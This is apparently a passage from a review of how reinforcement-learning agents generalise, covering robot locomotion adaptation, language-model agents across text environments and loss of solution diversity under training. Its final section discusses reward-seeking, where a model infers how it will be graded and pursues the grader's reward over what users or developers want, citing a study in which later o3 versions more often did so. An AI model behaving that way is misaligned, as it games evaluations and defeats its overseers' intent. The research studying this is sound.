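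A policy can detect a heavier load from half a second of memory, but it may need more to learn how to walk with an unfamiliar body. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) presents a policy that can use roughly 18 seconds of history and keeps its memory after a fall. It was trained on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. On ten simulated models of existing robots not seen in training, it covered 96% of the distance to a target on average, and 98% after 5 seconds of practice. Policies trained separately for each robot covered 99%, while a policy that received a description of the robot's body but had a shorter memory covered 78%.

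On real hardware, LocoFormer adapted to changes that its training had not included. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds and then began to move along with large swings of its thighs. Another robot, balancing on two legs without ankle motors, fell in its first trial and walked stably in its third. These demonstrations have no success rates, but they are hard to explain as recall of a particular training case. For example, none of the robots generated for training had three legs.

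### Acting on disagreement

Memory helps an agent gather evidence during an episode. An agent can also act more cautiously from the start if it can tell that its training did not settle what to do. This is the idea behind LEEP, the ensemble algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues derived from the epistemic POMDP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels. Each policy learns to earn reward and pays a penalty for departing from the combined policy

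$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose three policies give "left" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.2. The highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. A simple average would go left 72.5% of the time. If all four policies gave left 0.9, so would the combined policy. The combined policy therefore acts decisively where the four agree and tries more than one option where they don't.

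Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games. They chose these games because ordinary policies had a large generalisation gap on them. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. In Maze, averaging the policies did worse than taking the maximum. Four policies trained without the penalty improved on PPO in Maze but fell short of LEEP, so training four networks explains only part of the gain.

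LEEP only partly solves the problem its theory describes, because its policies have no memory. They can choose at random in an unfamiliar maze but can't remember which turns they have already tried. The method also needs several training levels. With only one, all four samples would be identical, and only random starting weights and chance in training could make the policies disagree.

### Danger and too little time

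If each trial carried an independent 5% risk of breaking the robot, it would survive eight trials 66% of the time and sixteen trials 44% of the time. Kumar, Fu and colleagues warn that even 3 to 5 minutes of walking data may be impossible to collect safely on rocky ground. In their own tests, they stopped after two trials when a method failed badly at a task, to protect the hardware.

Inference doesn't remove the danger, because the agent has to act while it is still uncertain. Suppose that in the reversed-motor example, the pole falls if x exceeds 1.5. From x = 1, the agent can safely try a correction of at most 0.3 in either direction, which leaves the two possible outcomes 0.6 apart, a difference that measurement noise could hide. From x = 1.25, any correction makes the pole fall for one of the two values of b, so the agent can no longer safely test which value is correct. Above 1.25,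 the pole falls even if the agent does nothing.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues report that their robot failed in this way when it dropped suddenly on stairs or caught several legs on rocks. They suggest adding a camera so that the robot can prepare for the ground before touching it. LocoFormer's first fall without ankle motors has a similar cause, and learning from that fall helps only if the robot survives it.

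Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a 68 kg four-legged robot to keep walking after a motor loses power. Fast corrective steps that can save a small robot are less feasible at that weight, so the policy also learned to change its stepping frequency. They tested the policy on uneven ground only in simulation, and tested the real robot on a flat floor.

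### The variation that memory needs

Most of the memory-based methods still change the training environment. Rapid motor adaptation randomises friction, payload and motors, and Li and colleagues randomise the robot's body as well. Gravina and colleagues simulate motor failures and give part of the training system information about which joints have failed. They say that many similar methods also rely on fault information that exists only in simulation.

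In a single unchanging environment, a policy has nothing to infer, so training gives it no incentive to use its memory. Using a small maze, Suau and colleagues showed that a network may even stop using a memory it once needed. The objection that it is often impossible to make or choose useful perturbations therefore applies to inference almost as much as to domain randomisation. LocoFormer weakens the part about choosing, since it could walk on three legs without having trained on three-legged robots. But training on such a wide range of robots took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-made space of training robots may be hard to design for other tasks.

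Search by trial depends less on such variation. Intelligent Trial and Error and URSA both built their repertoires without exposure to damage. For an engineer who has only the real machine and cannot alter it, URSA is the more relevant precedent, as long as the machine can survive both the training and the trials.

An agent can also combine the two approaches by storing policies that worked and recalling them when it recognises the conditions. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) describes such an agent. On a simulated two-legged runner, the agent sends a brief test signal through the motors and uses the response to identify the physics. It then chooses a stored policy using both this evidence and the returns it observes. In a pole-balancing task, it succeeded in 83.2% of tests across five environments. However, it learned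 new conditions more slowly than PPO, and it needs to reset the environment to evaluate new policies, which a robot that has fallen over cannot do.

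## Whether pretraining and many environments remove the problem: language-model agents

The Atari policies started from random weights and trained on a single game, so they had never learned that a red ball is still a ball. Language models start with much broader experience because they first learn from a vast amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn the model into an *agent*, which works through a task in steps by issuing commands and reading the results. An optimistic view is that brittleness is a problem of small networks trained from scratch, and that broad pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in many environments will end it.

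There are good reasons to expect language-model agents to be somewhat less brittle. They could learn from pretraining the human-like assumptions that Blüml and colleagues want to build in. In Procgen, more varied training closed the generalisation gap once policies had trained on thousands of levels. A language-model agent also usually has the whole episode in its input, which gives it the memory a policy needs to detect a hidden change.

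### Five text environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training carries over. They used the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 and five text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from ingredients, as in Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in BabyAI, it finds objects in a grid of rooms. The training algorithm, GRPO, runs each task several times (eight in this study) and makes the actions from the better attempts more likely.

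The agents generalised well to new tasks in the environment they were trained in. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100.

The gains were far smaller when the agent was tested in a different environment from the one it trained in. The table gives the change in score in the training environment and the average change in the other four.

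| Trained in | 3 billion: same environment | 3 billion: other four | 7 billion: same environment | 7 billion: other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training usually raised scores slightly in unseen environments, with gains in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen environment. The larger model did not transfer noticeably better, gaining 3.4 points on average against 3.3 for the smaller one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

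Moving to a new environment is also a much bigger change than changing a ball's color. An agent that moves from household chores to a search engine faces new commands, new kinds of text and a new goal. Weak transfer between such different tasks does not show that the agent would fail after a small change to a familiar task.

One result does resemble the failures in Atari. The 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it was trained on BabyAI. BabyAI can list the available actions at each step, but WebShop does not, and Xi and colleagues conclude from transcripts that the agent had come to depend on the list. If so, the list, like the opponent's paddle in Pong, was a cue that was reliable in training but missing in the test.

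However, the same training nearly doubled the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the list doesn't explain why one model's score fell so much while the other's rose. Training on a version of BabyAI without the list would test that explanation directly.

The transcripts also show that skill at writing search queries can transfer. Training on SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box. Afterward, it searched for the key details.

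In a transcript from SearchQA, an agent trained on ALFWorld repeated almost the same search until it failed. The picture-guessing agent of Ghosh and colleagues, which had no memory, similarly kept giving the same wrong label. The ALFWorld agent had its failed searches in its input, but memory helps only if training has taught the agent to use it.

### Training in more than one environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model forgot little, as its score in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points during the second stage, and by 9.3 at most. The paper says that the model matched or exceeded the performance of an agent trained only in the second environment, but the published scores are lower than that agent's in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average difference across all 20 pairs is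 2.3 points in that agent's favour.

Testing the agents trained in two environments on the other three gives a small test of whether variety improves transfer. In the environments they had not trained in, these agents scored on average 3.8 points above the untrained model. Agents trained in one environment had gained 3.4, so the second environment added very little. In ALFWorld, the average score fell from 26.6 before training to 23.0 after training in two other environments.

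The order of training also mattered. Agents that trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while those that trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that it helps to start with an environment that gives detailed feedback and then move to a stricter one. Within a single environment, starting with the easy tasks was also usually best.

Finally, they trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together. Both approaches performed similarly well across the five. This is useful to a developer who knows which environments an agent will work in. But they held out no environment for testing, so the result doesn't show that mixed training prepares an agent for an unseen one.

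Two environments are also far fewer than "many" implies. In Procgen, comparing one level with two would have given little indication of the results with 10,000. The two-environment experiment shows that adding any one environment is not enough, but it doesn't test whether adding hundreds or thousands would be.

### What makes a training environment transfer

Developers who can build only a limited number of environments need to know which ones help most. Liu, Guan and colleagues studied this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets).

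Their results were worse than those of Xi and colleagues. Training in one environment lowered the success rate in another in 16 of 18 comparisons. For example, training on ALFWorld cut success on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. In the earlier table, by contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 34.3 after ALFWorld training.

The model's starting point may explain part of the difference. The Llama model could hardly do WebShop until the researchers gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning there, and a skill learned so briefly may be easy to overwrite. A second version had also learned from recorded attempts in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld before the main training, and ALFWorld training cut its WebShop success only from 38.3% to 30.5%.

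But the recordings did not include Sokoban, and they did not keep performance on it from falling. After training on WebShop, the first version's success rate on Sokoban barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%, while the second version's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Broad preparation can therefore make an agent more robust on the tasks it covers but less robust on others, which is a problem if developers don't know what tasks people will use the agent for.

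Liu and colleagues ranked the four training environments by how well agents trained in each performed in the others. They compared this ranking with the length of the text describing each state and the number of steps an agent took per task, counting each failure as 50 steps.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per task | Rank for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
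| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best environments had both long descriptions and long tasks. Realism mattered less, since an abstract box puzzle prepared agents better than simulated housework did. But with only four environments, many other pairs of properties would fit the ranking equally well. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

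They therefore tried adding irrelevant text to the agent's observations in half of the training episodes, such as a remark about the colour of a wall or a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. The task, commands and rewards stayed the same. This is domain randomisation for text, similar to training an image-based policy on varied backgrounds.

Adding distracting text during training improved success in unseen environments in 11 of 15 comparisons, reduced it in three and made no difference in one. Across all 15, average success in unseen environments was 23.2% before reinforcement learning, 16.4% after ordinary training and 19.2% after training with the distracting text. The text thus prevented about two-fifths of the loss, while reducing success in the training environment only slightly.

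Liu and colleagues take this as proof that richer states cause better transfer. But the extra text made the observations more varied as well as longer, and variety alone could explain the benefit. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every observation would test the effect of length without adding variety.

Explicit reasoning also affected transfer. Agents trained to issue commands without first writing out their reasoning did worse in unseen environments in 13 of the 17 comparisons with published figures. In the most extreme case, agents from the second version trained on ALFWorld and tested on WebShop succeeded 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without it. In the training environment, reasoning made no consistent difference, and the first version did slightly better on ALFWorld without it, at 77% against 73%. As with the maze policies that earned the same training reward, it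 was not possible to tell from training performance which agents would do well elsewhere.

The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of their variety. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that developers should judge the variety of a set of environments by the abilities it requires, not by how different the descriptions look. Two shops that sell different goods may require the same ability, and a shop and a search engine may share a useful one even if their text has little in common.

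### When the icons change

The comparisons so far involve new tasks. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) comes closer to testing small variations, because it keeps the task and changes the interface. The researchers built a simulated application whose screens form a branching tree. The agent sees an image of the current screen and has to reach a named page by clicking icons that lead to other screens. The icons are unusual and have random names, so the agent can't guess from general knowledge where they lead.

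A 7-billion-parameter model first learned from recorded examples what the icons looked like and which screens they connected, then trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the version that learned by navigating the application itself.

| Change to the application | All tasks | One click | Several clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 69.9 | 52.4 |
| New icon images | 34.2 | 70.6 | 7.5 |
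| New icon names | 32.7 | 65.9 | 6.7 |
| Icons in new positions | 42.8 | 70.5 | 20.7 |
| Additional, irrelevant icons | 44.6 | 60.6 | 27.1 |

New images or names cut overall success roughly in half. Success fell by about the same amount for a version that used reinforcement learning only to correct single clicks. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that needed several clicks, which suggests the agents could still operate the screen but could no longer plan a sequence of steps through the application.

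The drop for new images and names is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks. The links between icons and screens were arbitrary, so the agent had to memorise them, and changing the icons took away knowledge it needed. Someone who had learned an underground railway map would also get lost if every station were renamed. Repainting the ball in Breakout is different because the old way of playing still works.

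Moving the icons was a fairer test because each icon kept its name and appearance, so an agent that had learned what the icons did should have found them in their new places. But success on tasks with several clicks fell from 52.4% to 20.7%. Pretraining on images and text had not stopped the agent from relying on the layout, even though an icon's position did not affect where it led.

Reinforcement learning still did better than imitation alone under all of these changes, though often by a small margin. Training in the simulator also helped somewhat outside it. After further training on data from real applications, the model averaged 72.0 across eight benchmarks if it had first learned by navigating the simulator, and 67.9 if it had not.

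These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each training run covered at most five environments. The strongest agents of 2026 are much more capable and have much broader training. The results show that pretraining does not remove brittleness in small models, but they can't establish how a leading agent would respond to changed tools, interfaces or wording. The tool-use tests by Zhou and colleagues included somewhat larger models, but most had no more than 32 billion parameters.

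### Fewer ways to solve a problem

An agent that knows several ways to solve a task can use another when one stops working, which was the idea behind SMERL. Reinforcement learning may leave a language model with fewer ways to solve a task.

Researchers usually measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

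$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@10 is 97%. A second model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is higher, at 50%, but more attempts don't help, so its pass@10 is also 50%.

Algorithms such as GRPO can push a model from the first pattern towards the second. GRPO gives attempt i at a task the score

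$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward for that attempt, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same task.

Successful attempts with the same reward get the same score, whatever method they used. If five of eight attempts succeed with one method and one succeeds with another, the more common method receives five times as much total reinforcement. It then becomes even more common, and the rarer method may disappear even though it worked.

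*MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k. Xi and colleagues also cite work that found a narrower range of behaviour after such training.

In the screen-navigation study, the agent trained only by imitation succeeded on its first attempt in 51.2% of tasks that needed two clicks, and at least once in five attempts in 74.2%. Reinforcement learning on single clicks raised first-attempt success to 59.7% but lowered success within five attempts to 70.1%. Learning by navigation gave 52.9% on the first attempt and 66.7% within five.

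The pattern reversed on longer tasks. With seven clicks, success within five attempts was 1.3% after imitation, 3.4% after training on single clicks and 8.3% after learning by navigation. Reinforcement learning can therefore add solutions where the model had almost none, as well as remove them where it had several. Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because extra routes to the same answer may not raise the score.

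One remedy is to reward a group of attempts together. If the reward depends on whether any attempt in the group succeeds, a rare approach becomes valuable whenever the common one fails. *MS-TTRL* lists several training methods of this kind, along with others that discourage the model from concentrating on a few high-reward solutions.

A higher pass@k on familiar problems does not show that the extra solutions will still work when the task changes. They may all depend on the same tool or the same wording, just as several gaits may depend on one sensor. For example, the solutions from Hedayatian and colleagues' repelling language models differed mainly in presentation. An agent also needs a way to check which of its attempts succeeded in order to benefit from having several.

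### What very broad training might favour

Training in more environments can remove shortcuts that work in only a few of them, such as heading for the corner of a maze instead of the cheese, but it does not stop every unintended strategy from earning reward. A language model might work out how its answers will be graded and then do whatever the grader rewards. This strategy, called *reward-seeking*, can earn a high reward wherever the model can infer the grading criteria, so varying details such as the cheese's location does not discourage it.

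Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

To see why this might happen, suppose training divides 100,000 episodes equally among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can get 10,000 episodes of practice if there are 10 environments, but only 10 episodes if there are 10,000. A habit that is useful everywhere can get practice in all 100,000 episodes in both cases.

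*Physics of RL*, a blog post, simulates this process to examine when the general habit, reward-seeking, becomes dominant. Each simulated attempt uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to the environment. Whichever earns more reward becomes more frequent, and both improve with practice. Adding environments eventually made reward-seeking dominant if it had an advantage on average and transferred between environments at least as well as the specific skills did. This took more environments when reward-seeking was rarer at the start.

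The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task. The argument also applies to any widely useful ability. A reader pointed out that arithmetic generalises well too, and nobody would call that reward-seeking. Broad training is attractive because it favours general skills, but the prediction is that it may also favour an unwanted one, reward-seeking.

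A trait can spread even if it does not raise the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructed a small example in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but another trait tended to accompany high quality. Reinforcement learning made that trait more common, though it could not do so if no action showed the trait at the start. Training in varied environments should help against accidental associations of this kind, because a trait that accompanies success in one environment may not do so in the next. It would not help against a trait that raises the reward in every environment.

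Evidence from real language models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions more often chose the one the grader would reward. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

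Both projects compared earlier and later versions of a model rather than models trained in different numbers of environments, so neither tests the prediction about variety. Ordinary robustness tests would not settle it either, because they measure whether an agent still earns a high return after a change, and a successful reward-seeker would.
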